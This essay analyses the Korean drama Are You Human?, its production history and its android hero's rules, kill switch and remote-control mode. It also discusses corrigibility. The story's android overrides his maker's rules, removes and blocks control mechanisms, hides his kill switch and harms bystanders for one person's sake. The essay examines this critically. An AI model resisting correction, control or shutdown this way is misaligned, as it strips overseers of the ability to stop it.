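# Are You Human?: the 2018 Korean drama about an android's rules, obedience and personhood

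## How the drama came to be made, and the story it sets up

*Are You Human?* (너도 인간이니?, *Neodo inganini?*) is a South Korean science-fiction romance written by Jo Jung-joo and directed by Cha Young-hoon. The public broadcaster KBS showed it on its KBS2 channel on Monday and Tuesday nights from 4 June to 7 August 2018, skipping three nights for the football World Cup. Its hero is an android, Nam Shin III, who takes the place of a company heir in a coma and has to pass for him among relatives, colleagues and enemies. Seo Kang-joon plays both the android and the heir.

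Some listings give 18 episodes and others 36, and both are right. KBS planned 18 episodes of 70 minutes, and KOCCA's *Are you Human*, an export listing from the Korea Creative Content Agency, still gives that number. By the broadcast in 2018, KBS had followed its rivals MBC and SBS in splitting each night's episode in two, so viewers saw 36. Netflix's *Are You Human* returns to hour-long episodes, so broadcast episode 16 is the second half of Netflix's episode 8. The primary text is Jo's script, which RH Korea published in two volumes in 2018. Korean scholarship on the drama cites the script by the 36 half-length episodes.

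### The title

*Neodo inganini* literally means "you-too human-are?", in the informal speech that Koreans use with friends and children. The "you" is most obviously the android, but Lee Da-un (이, 2018), a literary scholar at Chungnam National University, argues in *포스트휴먼 시대의 텔레비전드라마* ("TV Dramas in the Post-Human Era") that it also includes the people around him, who lie, betray and kill while he keeps to the principles they gave him. For the android, the question is about what kind of thing he is, while for the people it is about how they behave, much as an English speaker might ask a cruel man whether he calls himself human. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a machine could act better than everyone around it and still have no inner life.

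The drama's promoters also had the second reading in mind. KBS Media, the broadcaster's distribution company, told foreign buyers in KOCCA's *ARE YOU HUMAN*, a separate export listing, that the android seems "more humanlike and better than actual human beings". Before the premiere, Seo Kang-joon described the android in Soompi's *Seo Kang Joon Shares The Reason For Choosing To Star* as "more like a human than an actual human being". Some of the foreign titles lost part of this meaning. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Neodo Inganini* lists *Are You Human Too?* for the United States and *Are You Human?* for Singapore. The Russian title keeps the "too" and the Ukrainian one drops it. One of the two Japanese titles replaces the question with a statement meaning "You are a robot".

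### From a shelved plan to a finished series

Lee traces Jo's idea to 2008, when Jo planned a television drama with an AI robot, but that drama never reached production. On Lee's account, public interest in artificial intelligence jumped after the "AlphaGo shock" of March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within about two years, the terrestrial channels, which Lee considers conservative, had put out three dramas about humanoid robots. A KBS chief producer, Lee Geon-jun, told the newspaper Hankyoreh in 2017 that the story was now plausible because people could imagine a robot close to a human.

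The AlphaGo match probably does more to explain why KBS was willing to spend money on the story than why anyone thought of it. According to Soompi's *Seo Kang Joon And Gong Seung Yeon Complete Filming* (2017), planning the drama took more than two years. Filming ended in November 2017, so even counting back from then, planning began in 2015 at the latest, before the match.

The other two robot dramas came from MBC. In *Borg Mom* (September to December 2017), a humanoid robot with implanted motherly feeling takes over the childcare and housework. *I'm Not a Robot* (December 2017 to January 2018) is about a man who is allergic to people and takes in what he believes is a robot. Its director, Jung Dae-yoon, said in Soompi's *Chae Soo Bin Talks About What Makes 'I Am Not A Robot'* that its real focus was the woman who pretends to be the machine, and he described both shows as light, easy comedy.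 In Jo's plot, by contrast, a machine pretends to be a man whom the people around it have already tried to kill.

Filming ran from late June to 29 November 2017, and the production cost more than 10 billion won, about 9.2 million US dollars. The crew filmed for one week in the Czech Republic, where the android's maker has her laboratory. The Czech Film Commission's *Are You Human Too?* lists Monster Union as the production company and the filming locations as the spa town of Karlovy Vary and the village of Hřensko, from 31 August to 6 September. Karlovy Vary appears as itself in two of the 18 episodes, according to Film New Europe's *South Korean TV Series Wrapped Shooting in Karlovy Vary*. A film special-effects team oversaw some of the more intensive scenes, according to Dramabeans' *Snow, steam, and back-hugs in Seo Kang-joon's robot drama* (2017).

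The makers had shot and edited all 18 episodes more than half a year before the premiere, at a time when many Korean dramas were still being filmed as they aired. Viewers' reactions in the summer of 2018 could therefore have had little influence on how the android's story ends. Foreign buyers saw a teaser at the trade fair MIPCOM in 2017, and the first Cannes International Series Festival screened the drama in April 2018. It was not in competition; CJ ENM's *Mother nominated at the 1st Cannes International Series Festival* lists the tvN drama *Mother* as the only Asian competitor.

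### The characters

Most of the characters own, work for or want to take over PK Group, a family-run car maker.

- Nam Shin III is the adult android, third in a series that Oh Ro-ra built in the likeness of her son.
- The human Nam Shin, 28 when the main story begins, is the heir to PK Group and has a bad public reputation that he partly stages.
- Oh Ro-ra (Kim Sung-ryung), whose name some translations write as Laura Oh, is the human Nam Shin's mother and the android's maker.
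- Kang So-bong (Gong Seung-yeon), a former martial-arts fighter whose career ended with an injury, guards the heir and sells pictures of him on the side.
- Ji Young-hoon (Lee Joon-hyuk), the heir's secretary and only friend, grew up in an orphanage that PK Group funded.
- Nam Gun-ho (Park Yeong-gyu), the heir's grandfather, chairs the company and is in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease.
- Seo Jong-gil (Yu Oh-seong), a senior director, wants the company for himself.
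- Seo Ye-na (Park Hwan-hee), Seo Jong-gil's daughter, is the heir's fiancée, and keener on the marriage than he is.
- David (Choi Deok-moon) designed most of the android's body.

Cha had Seo Kang-joon play the android in person, without a computer-generated double. Lee points out that an android with a live actor's face never enters the "uncanny valley". The roboticist Mori Masahiro proposed that people like a machine more as it grows more humanlike, but find it unpleasant when it falls just short of full likeness. Because Nam Shin III has a human face, viewers sympathize with him easily, but their sympathy is poor evidence of how they would respond to a real machine.

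### The lecture and the seizure of the boy

Episode 1 opens in a laboratory, where a woman fits a small boy's face to a child-sized machine. He wakes, introduces himself as Nam Shin I and hugs her when she cries, as she has programmed him to. The story goes back one year. Dramabeans' *Are You Human Too*, a scene-by-scene recap, describes Oh Ro-ra on a stage in South Korea, in front of a projection that calls her the Korean Einstein of artificial intelligence. She tells the audience that she wants to make an android nobody could tell from a human, and she shows them a picture of a boy. The boy, her son, stands up in the front row and objects that he is a person, not a robot. She jokes that she sometimes wishes he were an obedient robot. He answers that he is human and takes no orders, and she teases him that one day she will build a robot with his face.

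Mother and son are teasing each other, but the joke rests on the idea that a person, unlike a robot, can refuse to do what people say. If that is the test, the android she later builds can become a person only by disobeying somebody, and she has just said, though jokingly, that obedience is what she would like about a robot.

Within minutes, what happens to the boy challenges the definition. Outside the lecture, Seo Jong-gil's men drag him into a car. Seo explains that the chairman has sent for his grandson. Oh Ro-ra's husband, Nam Jung-woo, has died while visiting his father, the chairman, and was cremated the night before. Seo calls the death a suicide, but in Lee's account of the whole plot, Seo murdered Nam. The chairman had disowned Nam and never accepted the marriage, and he now means to raise the boy as his successor.

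Oh Ro-ra drives through the gates of the chairman's mansion to get the boy back. He comes out and tells her that he likes it there, that his father died because of her, and that he will die too if she returns. Then he goes inside and meekly asks his grandfather to confirm that nothing will happen to his mother now that he has said what he was told to say. The child who doesn't obey commands has obeyed this one to the letter because someone more powerful threatened his mother. The difference between a person and a robot therefore can't simply be that nobody can command a person. Seo warns Oh Ro-ra that the boy will get hurt if she persists, and she flies home alone.

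### Three androids and a living original

Oh Ro-ra finishes Nam Shin I about a year later, around 1998 by the recap's dates. He has the face of the son she lost and a body so limited that he falls down the stairs on his first trip outside. In 2004, when the son is fourteen, she uses new photographs of him to build Nam Shin II, who is taller and has an older face. He manages the stairs and asks her how to smile. When he first wakes, he asks his mother why she has become so short. The question only makes sense if he remembers looking up at her as Nam Shin I, which suggests that the same mind continues from one body to the next. By the time she builds Nam Shin III in 2015, she has invented a "bio-ink" in which synthetic muscle grows over the metal frame, and he can move and smile like a man.

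Oh Ro-ra models the androids on her living son and keeps them up to date. Early publicity got this wrong. In one Soompi article, a father sets up the robot after his son falls into a coma, and in another, on Seo Kang-joon, the mother orders it built as a replacement after the accident. In the drama, the father has been dead for some twenty years, and Nam Shin III has lived with Oh Ro-ra for three years before anything happens to the son. She made him because she missed her son, and only later is he used as a stand-in at a car company, which he wasn't designed for.

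The android comforts her only partly. Sometimes the sight of him makes her cry for her human son. He registers the tears and hugs her, and to the Dramabeans reviewer she seemed painfully aware that he is not the real thing. The reviewer's one complaint about the opening was that it left unclear whether Nam Shin III has human-like feelings or only reacts as programmed.

### The attack and the substitution

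In 2018 the human Nam Shin goes looking for his mother and stages a scandal to cover his departure. He pays Kang So-bong, through a reporter, to photograph him secretly, then catches her at the airport, smashes the camera and slaps her to the floor in front of a crowd. She loses her job. He slips onto a plane to the Czech Republic, missing the launch of PK Group's driverless car. One of Seo Jong-gil's men follows him with orders to make sure he never returns.

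The heir and the android cross paths in a street market. *Are You Human Too*, LollyPip's Dramabeans recap of episodes 3 and 4, describes what the android was thinking. He notices a stranger with his own face and name, and a man with a gun behind the stranger. He puts on the same hat and hoodie as the stranger and leads the gunman the wrong way, with no idea why the two of them look alike. A little later the heir and the android see each other across a road. The heir steps off the kerb, and a truck driver runs him down on purpose. Oh Ro-ra rushes over and begs her son to wake up. Watching her, Nam Shin III understands who the stranger is, and presumably what that makes him. The gunman shoots the truck driver just as the driver starts to report a second Nam Shin, so Seo Jong-gil believes the heir is dead and doesn't know about a double.

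Ji Young-hoon, who has followed his employer to the Czech Republic, arrives at Oh Ro-ra's house and scolds Nam Shin III at the door, mistaking the android for his employer. Once he understands the situation, he tells Oh Ro-ra that if Seo finds the heir, Seo will have him taken off life support and claim the company, and that only the heir's return can stop Seo. Oh Ro-ra asks Nam Shin III, as a favour, to go to Seoul and protect her son's place. He thinks for a minute and agrees. She thanks him and apologises, and he hugs her and asks her not to be sad.

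It matters that she asks, since she programmed him and could presumably have given an order. Her apology suggests that she knows she is taking something from him. But she is the person he exists to comfort, and she is more distressed than he has ever seen her. Nothing in the scene shows whether he could have refused.

Young-hoon then trains Nam Shin III in a simulation room that reproduces the chairman's house and everyone in it. The android fails repeatedly, mostly because his maker designed him to behave better than the heir he has to impersonate. He returns the bows of the household staff, and Young-hoon has to explain that the heir is rude and doesn't greet them. He also tries to sit near the grandfather, whom the heir avoids, and nearly kisses Seo Ye-na, whom the heir treats as a sister.

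Nam Shin III's first public test is the launch of the driverless car. Seo Jong-gil is on stage, presenting it in the heir's absence, when the car rolls out with the android in the back seat. He gets out, politely invites Seo to sit down and takes over the presentation, and the chairman and the executives accept him as the heir. Afterwards, Young-hoon reminds him that he is there to become the real Nam Shin and that, for his mother's sake, nobody must find him out. Nam Shin III nods, and LollyPip describes him as dejected.

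## The android's rules and how he begins to change them (episodes 1 to 16)

Moments after first waking, the child android Nam Shin I recites what he calls rule number one, that he must hug a person who cries. Nam Shin III still follows it some twenty years later. Lee names three other built-in rules: the android follows the rules of human society, helps people in danger and never harms a human. In Lee's view, these rules make him an ethical robot as well as a copy of a man.

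Lee compares the rules with the three laws of robotics that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". KearaMH (2018), who writes about Korean dramas on the site MyDramaList, makes the same comparison and is much less happy with the result. Asimov's laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the first law.
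3. A robot must protect itself, except where doing so conflicts with the first or second law.

Together, the android's rules about harm and danger cover Asimov's first law. Lee's list has no equivalent of the other two laws, which are a general duty to obey people and a duty of self-protection. Nam Shin III rescues anybody, whatever the harm to himself, and Lee thinks he can do so because he is a machine, without a living body or the feelings that come with one.

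People give him instructions all the time, above all to imitate the heir and not get caught, but he follows them unevenly, which suggests that he has no general rule to obey. *Review: Are You Human Too?*, on the Korean-drama blog The Fangirl Verdict (2018), gives several examples. In episode 8 he ignores Ji Young-hoon's order to stay in the house, and Young-hoon later realises that this was wiser. In episode 10 he stops in the middle of a road crossing, with traffic honking at him, because Kang So-bong has told him not to move. By episode 14 he won't readily listen to anyone else unless she approves. Asimov's second law would require him to obey Young-hoon as much as he obeys her.

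He also doesn't treat "keep the rules of human society" as a strict ban on breaking them, and didn't before he met any of these people. According to Dramabeans, on the market trip in the opening episodes he catches a cheese seller giving short weight by exactly fifty grams, shortly after hacking a pedestrian crossing because he was impatient for the light to change. His whole career at PK Group is a deception of its shareholders.

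### The hug on stage and the fire

The first clash between a built-in rule and an instruction comes at the launch of the driverless car in episode 3. So-bong has just found out that the heir arranged the secret photographs that led to her losing her job. She storms onto the stage, mistakes Nam Shin III for the heir, accuses him of treating her like a toy, and starts to cry. Nam Shin III has been trained to be rude, but he hugs her in front of the reporters and whispers that this is the rule. Young-hoon tells him afterwards that this was dangerous. At this point, a built-in rule clearly outweighs the instruction to imitate the heir.

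At the same event, according to Dramabeans, Seo Jong-gil tries to embarrass Nam Shin III with a question about the car. Two motorcyclists are approaching, one with a helmet and one without, and Seo asks which the car should hit if it can't avoid hitting one of them. The executives mutter that the rider with the helmet should live because he is following the law. Nam Shin III asks them to suppose that this rider is a hundred years old and the other is a teenager. Then he says that humans must decide whom to kill and whom to save. The audience applauds, although he hasn't said which rider the car should hit.

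In episode 4 he has to make a decision of this kind himself. At a club where the company's guests are celebrating, a sparkler sets fire to a banner, a pan boils over onto a gas line, and the building catches fire. Nam Shin III, who is across the street with Young-hoon, scans the people who have escaped and walks calmly into the fire. When Young-hoon tries to hold him back, the android throws him to the ground. Young-hoon phones Oh Ro-ra, who explains that the android has gone into disaster mode, in which he puts all his power into saving lives. Everything else shuts down, including his memories, so he doesn't recognise people he knows.

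Inside, he pushes at a locked door until the concrete around it crumbles, and starts carrying people out. He finds three women and goes first to the one in the worst condition. Another begs him to take her instead, saying the others will die anyway. He pulls off her high heels, tells her to save herself, and carries the other two out, one over each shoulder. Later he catches a falling balcony on his back before it crushes So-bong. As he carries her, she feels a heart pounding and insists it must be his, but he tells her he doesn't have one.

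He chooses among the three women by a simple policy: the worst injured come first, and anyone who can walk should walk. He doesn't consider who deserves to live or whom he likes. Disaster mode makes this easier because it stops him from recognising friends he might favour. But the memory loss doesn't seem to be complete. The Fangirl Verdict notes that in episode 5 he knows the women he rescued and can repeat what he said to one of them. The reviewer guesses, charitably, that he read about it in the news.

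His treatment of Young-hoon also matters for what comes later, because it shows that he is willing to use some force on a person who blocks a rescue, well before So-bong becomes important to him. Either throwing someone to the ground doesn't count as harm, or helping people in danger can outweigh the rule against harming people.

### Comfort for those who want it

So-bong finds out in episode 7 that he is a robot. She has taken a job as his bodyguard while spying for Seo Jong-gil, and her first reaction is disgust. In episode 10 he asks for her help. He wants to hide what he is from Seo, but he also wants other people not to be frightened of him. They settle into a half-comic arrangement in which he is her slave, and she teaches him more than anyone else does.

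At first he hugs people whenever they cry, and this gets him into difficulty. Lee lists several things about people that confuse the android, such as what they mean by "soon", why they lie, and why they sometimes want comfort when they cry and sometimes want to be left alone. So-bong advises him to comfort only people who want it, and KearaMH notes that he asks first from then on.

In episode 16, he explains the new version of the rule to the robot vacuum cleaner he has made friends with. According to Dramabeans, he says that his mother, Oh Ro-ra, cried that day and he couldn't hug her because she would rather be with the human Nam Shin. She made the hugging rule for her own comfort, but once he takes her wishes into account he can no longer use it on her. The new version is also much harder for him to follow, because he has to detect tears and then work out what the person is thinking to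 know whether they want him there.

### Why he pushes Ye-na

In the other, more drastic change, the android pushes Seo Ye-na to the ground in front of a crowd when she kicks So-bong. By then, Ye-na has learned that her fiancé is in a coma and that a machine has taken his place. She has made the android stand in a corner like an object and removed his power source to prove that he isn't human.

Episode 15 opens with his thoughts in the split second after the push. He says that his mother was the first human he ever saw and that his number one rule was for her. Now he has replaced it with a rule to protect So-bong at all costs, and he doesn't know why. He comes up with three possible reasons, none of which satisfies him: he has got used to her habit of doing extreme things, his algorithm adapted when he became her slave, and so much physical contact has made him feel close to her.

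Under the old priorities, the hugging rule wouldn't have applied to the kick, because it takes effect only when somebody cries. He would have had to hug Ye-na only if she had cried afterwards. The rule about danger would have given him a reason to stop her, and the rule about harm a reason not to hurt her while doing so. He could have satisfied both by standing between the two women or taking hold of Ye-na's arm. According to a line from episode 13 that Lee quotes, he is a thousand times stronger than a human, so he could have stopped her without knocking her over.

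The android's push is easier to understand with "protect So-bong at all costs" as his first rule. Taken literally, the phrase puts So-bong's safety above everything else, including Ye-na's safety. But he says only that the new rule has replaced the hugging rule. He doesn't say where the rule against harming people stands, and the drama never gives a complete ranking. If the numbers are a ranking, then hugging people who cry used to matter more than not harming them, which would be an odd way to design a safe machine. Perhaps the rule against harm has no number because it is an absolute limit on all the others. Lee's wording suggests this, and in that case no new first rule could permit him to push Ye-na.

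So-bong reacts more practically than he does. She tells him to help Ye-na up and hisses at them both to make it look like a lovers' quarrel. In the car she suggests he apologise, and Ye-na replies that she doesn't want an apology from a robot. When So-bong later asks him why he defended her so fiercely, he says he isn't sure.

He handles the next incident much better. At a bridal shop in episode 15, Ye-na gets So-bong to photograph her in a wedding dress, and the shopkeeper insults So-bong for taking pictures. Nam Shin III horrifies the shopkeeper by saying that he gave the order and asking whether the insults were meant for him. Nam Shin III then poses for a picture with Ye-na, holding her close as a fiancé would, and warns her not to mistreat So-bong again. He protects So-bong without touching anyone in anger, and he stays in character as the heir. He can follow the new rule without violence,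 so the push looks more like a clumsy first attempt than something he had to do.

Oh Ro-ra hears about the push and demands to know why he is making rules that override hers, but an alarm from her son's sickroom interrupts them before he answers. The Fangirl Verdict says he is changing his own programming and breaking through the limits of his design. Lee attributes his development to deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on examples, and the android himself says that his algorithm adapted. If Oh Ro-ra built a machine that learns from the people around it, a change in whom it cares about most might instead be the machine working normally. Her anger shows that she didn't want this result, but her design may still have allowed it.

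### So-bong tells him to obey nobody

Nam Shin III is already becoming less obedient. When So-bong asks him to call a taxi after the bridal shop, he grins, tells her he doesn't want to and starts walking. Earlier in episode 15, the chairman tells him that he prefers the new, livelier grandson to the old one, but would call him a fake if the change hadn't come from his own will. Nam Shin III answers that he is the Nam Shin of the present and made his own decision to change. He says this while impersonating the real Nam Shin, but it is also roughly true of the android himself.

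In episode 16 So-bong has to meet Seo Jong-gil, who suspects her, and Nam Shin III is almost frantic to come with her. She gently tells him that protection, like comfort, only counts if the person wants it, and he lets her go. He soon notices that she has left her mother's locket behind, and when he can't trace her phone he takes the locket to her father's boxing gym. Her father gets drunk, weeps about her ruined fighting career and falls asleep with his head in the android's lap. Nam Shin III sits there all night to avoid waking him.

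The next day at PK Group, So-bong overhears Oh Ro-ra and Young-hoon discussing the kill switch that will destroy Nam Shin III once the human Nam Shin wakes up. She rushes to the gym, drags the android outside and shouts at him for coming. He says he was only following his rule to protect her. He picks up her bag to carry it, and she snatches it back.

In the script, which Lee quotes, she then tells him that he is no longer her tin can or her flunky, or anybody else's. She tells him to listen to nobody and to act and decide on his own judgment. He objects that he isn't supposed to, because he has to imitate the human Nam Shin. She answers that Nam Shin is Nam Shin and he is himself. Then she resigns as his bodyguard, thanks him with a bow and walks away.

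So-bong shouts at the android to stop taking orders, which is paradoxical because she is giving him one. But on Lee's list of rules, she doesn't have to reprogram anything. The android's objection mentions no rule he must obey, only the role he is playing, which Oh Ro-ra had asked him to take on as a favour. So-bong is the first person to tell him that he may refuse. He uses this freedom at once by going after her and stopping her from leaving.

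As he does so, he finally explains the new rule to himself. He made it for So-bong because she is the only person who sees him for what he is. Dramabeans and The Fangirl Verdict both place this explanation in episode 16, while Lee cites a nearly identical line from episode 17. Her speech can't have caused the rule, since he had already made it when he pushed Ye-na. He must be thinking of how she treated him earlier, for instance when she stood up for him against Ye-na. He is arguably unfair to David, who calls him son, and Dramabeans would add Young-hoon to the people who value him as an individual. He also leaves out Oh Ro-ra, though he has lived with her much longer than he has known So-bong.

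### KearaMH's complaint

KearaMH, writing on 31 July 2018 after seeing 24 of the drama's 36 episodes, concluded that Jo picks and chooses when the rules apply. KearaMH describes three duties for the android, modelled on Asimov's laws. He must pretend to be the heir to keep the heir from harm, obey people exactly so that he isn't discovered, and keep his cover so that he isn't destroyed. He fails at all three. He promises Oh Ro-ra and Young-hoon that he will do as they say, then does something else. KearaMH sees no sign that Jo meant this as growth, and argues that a robot caught between rules like Asimov's should end up running in circles instead of becoming sentient.

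The circles come from "Runaround", where a robot called Speedy endlessly circles a pool of selenium because he has been ordered to collect it but going near it is dangerous. The men gave the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened his self-protection because he was expensive, so the laws of obedience and self-protection happen to balance. When one of the men puts himself in danger, the first law takes over and Speedy rescues him. Nam Shin III clearly ranks one rule above another, so it makes sense that he never gets stuck.

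The charge of disobedience is also fairly weak. KearaMH assumes that robots obey orders, but Lee's list leaves out Asimov's law of obedience. The people around Nam Shin III gave him his duties to imitate the heir and stay hidden, and a machine can disregard such instructions without violating its own code.

KearaMH has better evidence about harm. Nam Shin III has said aloud that he can't hurt people, but the article cites both the push and a scene in a lounge with Ye-na and her friends. In the lounge, a man pesters him for So-bong's phone number. Nam Shin III refuses, then grabs the man's arm and twists it. When Ye-na offers to supply the number herself, Nam Shin III makes everyone's phones explode.

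The Fangirl Verdict places the scene in episode 17, after So-bong has told him to use his own judgment, and describes it as an enjoyable, convincing impression of the heir. Imitating the heir would explain his manner, since the heir once slapped So-bong to the floor of an airport. But when So-bong released him from obeying people, she said nothing about hurting them. Her safety is barely at stake, because the worst that can happen is that an unpleasant man gets her number. He also blows up the phones of bystanders who have done nothing. His narration in episode 15 explains why he puts So-bong first, but not why he gives so little weight to other people's safety.

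The scene also conflicts with Lee's claim that Nam Shin III never harms a human, for which Lee's evidence is that he spares even Seo Jong-gil. If "harm" means serious injury, the rule might permit throwing Young-hoon to the ground, pushing Ye-na and twisting an arm, but setting off explosions in people's hands or pockets would still be hard to reconcile with it.

KearaMH doubted that the remaining twelve episodes would change this. In episode 33, Nam Shin III admits to So-bong that if he had stayed close to the heir or Seo Jong-gil, he would have abandoned his rules and become a robot that hurts people. Jo evidently did think the android could lose his rule against harm, though Nam Shin III says he kept it because of So-bong, for whom he had blown up the phones.

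## Shutdown, remote control and love (episodes 16 to 36)

In episode 10, Oh Ro-ra installs a kill switch in Nam Shin III, who is in Seoul impersonating her son as a favour to her. The switch can destroy the android permanently. In episode 16, according to Dramabeans, she tells Ji Young-hoon that she hopes she won't have to use it soon, but that using it is inevitable once her son wakes.

Oh Ro-ra is thinking of her son when she installs the emergency stop in episode 10. Engineers usually fit such a switch in case a machine becomes dangerous, but Nam Shin III hasn't yet made his rule about Kang So-bong or pushed Seo Ye-na. Lee says she installs it to protect her son, so that the motherly love that led her to build the android now leads her to treat him as a mere machine. The Fangirl Verdict puts it down to guilt at having filled her son's place with a robot, which she was prepared to destroy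 if that would make her son feel a little better.

Neither motive makes the android's destruction inevitable. Only one Nam Shin can run PK Group, but the android could go back to his old home in the Czech Republic. She must believe that her son couldn't bear the android existing at all, and she turns out to be right.

Oh Ro-ra also has a manual control mode, which lets an operator move the android's body against his will. Commenters on Dramabeans recall that it worked through a watch she had put on him for his sham wedding to Ye-na. When he learns that So-bong is in danger, he takes off the watch and leaves to rescue her. In Netflix's synopsis of episodes 17 and 18, Oh Ro-ra considers what to do as he departs from his rules, so the watch was probably her response to his disobedience.

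Episode 19 also reveals that the chairman, Nam Gun-ho, has secretly paid for the android's artificial intelligence and keeps Nam Shin III's entire brain on servers at PK Group's premises. Nam Shin III can take off a watch, but he still depends on those servers to think.

### The heir gives an order

The human Nam Shin wakes before most people know it, and by the end of episode 22 he is well enough to change places with the android. In episode 24 Oh Ro-ra tells Nam Shin III to leave and never come back, or she will die. Her son had sent her away with much the same threat in episode 1, on the chairman's orders. The android can tell that she is lying. The Fangirl Verdict finds this more discerning than the average human, although he has a built-in lie detector that works when he holds someone's hand.

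In a scene from episode 26 that Lee quotes, the heir asks whether Nam Shin III has forgotten that he was made as a stand-in, and says the android need only do as he is told. The android asks why he must. He says he is helping the heir, who isn't his master and has no right to order him. He adds that if the heir wants something, he should ask politely and not threaten.

The facts support the android in this exchange. Oh Ro-ra built him for her own comfort and only later asked him to impersonate her son. Even if she had built him as a stand-in, it wouldn't obviously follow that the heir could command him. The heir is the person he was made to resemble, and he neither designed the android nor paid for him. Oh Ro-ra and the chairman have stronger claims to command him on those grounds, but the android's answer would rule out theirs too, because he says that anyone he is helping has to ask rather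 than give orders.

The heir responds by gouging two deep gashes in the android's face with a wrench. When Oh Ro-ra runs in calling "Shin-ah!", Nam Shin III turns round, and the heir grabs him and screams that he is the real Shin. Oh Ro-ra later tells her son to break the android some more if it makes him feel better.

His grievance is more reasonable than his behaviour suggests. Dramabeans describes a flashback in which he vows, as a boy, to stay with his grandfather only until the old man dies, because his mother's safety depends on his staying. When he finally went to look for her, he saw the android in the street and wondered whether she had left him and made a robot without thinking about how he had lived. He asks So-bong how she would like it if something with her face and clothes turned up and took her father, and everyone said it was better than her.

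He is right to fear being replaced but wrong about what the android wants. In episode 28 his grandfather the chairman, who earlier faked dementia and now really has it, tries to replace him by offering Nam Shin III everything. The android replies that robots have no ambition, especially for taking things from others.

The Fangirl Verdict points out the irony that Nam Shin III, who isn't supposed to have free will, breaks away from the heir, while Young-hoon, who has no programming to overcome, keeps serving him for most of the story. Young-hoon doesn't punch the heir until episode 31.

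### Manual control mode in the heir's hands

The heir's crude first method is to take the android's battery. In episode 28 he follows So-bong and Nam Shin III to the cinema, waits for the android to go out for napkins, removes the battery and sits down in his seat. He has also asked Young-hoon about manual control mode, saying he is just curious. By then he has overheard that his grandfather knew about the impostor all along. According to epguides.tv's *Episode 29*, he asks his mother how to destroy the android, and she tries to avoid the subject but ends up giving him manual control. In the Korean synopsis in TheTVDB's *Episode 29* (2020), he demands manual control. She may have thought giving him control was less bad than telling him how to destroy the android.

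He uses it to make Nam Shin III violent. Viewers in *Some thoughts on AYHT 29-30*, a Dramabeans discussion, describe him making the android attack the chairman and then So-bong. A camera records Nam Shin III attacking her in a lift. In episode 31, by Lee's numbering, the heir tries to make Nam Shin III kill the chairman, but the android blocks the command. Afterwards Nam Shin III seems frightened of what he has done and offers to walk off a building to avoid hurting anyone again.

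Oh Ro-ra had built a machine with a rule against harming people, then added a control that let an operator override that rule. Lee concludes that a malicious user could turn even an ethically designed AI into a killing machine.

The way the heir gets manual control makes the problem worse. His mother, Oh Ro-ra, is not malicious, and the chairman would have been in no danger from manual control if she had kept it to herself. But she feels too guilty towards her son to refuse him. Trusting her with the override therefore means also trusting anyone she might give it to and anyone who might steal it.

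This argument works better against remote control than against a kill switch. The heir could use manual control mode to attack other people, but he could use the kill switch only to destroy the android. If Nam Shin III were just equipment, that would be vandalism, and a society might reasonably accept some risk of vandalism to have a reliable way to stop a dangerous machine. Anyone who thinks the android has interests of his own will consider his destruction much worse than vandalism.

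### What if his values were bad?

Nam Shin III's refusals turn out well because Jo Jung-joo wrote him as kind. If he had wanted to kill the chairman and the heir had been trying to stop him, his ability to block a command would have been disastrous. Lee similarly calls it somewhat naive to assume that an AI will stay good as long as people don't misuse it, and simplistic to suppose that a machine will develop in a good direction through deep learning. Lee also quotes the director, Cha Young-hoon, as saying that Nam Shin III grows but never does anything beyond common sense.

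The critics' best evidence is the android's admission in episode 33 that without So-bong, he would have become a robot that hurts people. If he is right, his good values depended on who spent time with him and weren't guaranteed by his design, and So-bong met him more or less by accident. With worse company he would have been just as strong and just as able to block commands, and people would have badly needed an override controlled by someone decent.

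AI safety researchers call an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down *corrigibility*. Corrigibility matters most when the AI disagrees with the correction, because the fault people are trying to fix may be causing the disagreement.

The term "corrigible" helps explain what the android does, though neither Lee nor the reviewers use it. A corrigible machine would have to accept shutdown from the right person even when it saw no need. The android isn't corrigible in episode 19, when he takes off Oh Ro-ra's watch, or in episode 31, when he blocks the heir's command. His offer to walk off the building doesn't show corrigibility either, even though he would accept his own destruction to keep people safe, because he would be acting on his own judgment. A version of him with worse judgment wouldn't make the offer.

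A designer could answer that blocking a murder is different from resisting correction, because manual control mode lets someone else use Nam Shin III's body without correcting anything in him. The designer could build an android that refuses to be used as a weapon but still lets an accountable person switch it off. Nobody in the drama tries this. Oh Ro-ra gives complete control to whoever has the device, and the only protection against misuse is the android's refusal.

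The android resists shutdown less than he resists control. By episode 34 he has got hold of the kill switch and hidden it behind a sofa cushion. This exasperates viewers in CHARLIE's *AYHT thoughts* (2018), a thread on Dramabeans, and one wonders why such an intelligent robot doesn't open the switch and disable it. He leaves it working, and the heir finds it.

### Friendship and the wish to weep

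In Jo's script for episode 21, Nam Shin III tells Young-hoon that he finally understands what the human Nam Shin is to Young-hoon. He has worked this out from agreeing to be friends with So-bong. He reasons that a friend always stays beside you, so Young-hoon wants to protect the heir just as So-bong wants to protect the android. Young-hoon says it's similar. Nam Shin III then jokes that Young-hoon might like to be his friend too, since the android looks exactly like the heir.

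He has learned a concept from one case, applied it correctly to another, and understood it well enough to see why the joke is funny. He could do all this without feeling anything for either of them. So-bong seems to accept that possibility. When she tells him in episode 22 that she likes him, she says it's all right if he feels nothing, because she expects nothing back.

The narration in episode 25 is harder to explain away. Nam Shin III wonders what it would be like if he weren't a robot and could be sad to part from So-bong, be happy with her, and cry for her. He then reminds himself that he is a robot, and he also pictures himself crying. Lee connects this with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's view that humans are distinguished by imagination, the ability to step back from the world and ask whether things could have been different.

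Nam Shin III passes that test, since he asks this kind of question. He also seems to contradict himself. He says he can't be sad about parting from her but wishes he could be. If a person said this, we would probably think he was already sad and hadn't recognised it. So-bong takes roughly this view, telling him that he is learning about his feelings as many people have to. Alternatively, he may be able to represent a situation that doesn't exist and prefer it to the real one without feeling hurt. His wish is evidence of a preference, but it doesn't settle whether he has the feelings he wishes for.

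Their date in episode 28 can also be read both ways. So-bong is disappointed that he can't play the piano, so he scans instructional videos and immediately plays for her. At the cinema he ignores the film and watches her cry at it. One viewer in *Some thoughts on AYHT 29-30* was surprised that So-bong had no doubts about him that evening, because he plays like a machine and isn't saddened by the story. He doesn't seem to care about music or films, but he does care about what So-bong wants and what upsets her, at least in the sense that he pays close attention to it.

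When the heir takes his seat, So-bong realises who is beside her after his eyes fill with tears. At this point in the story, she can tell him from the android by his tears.

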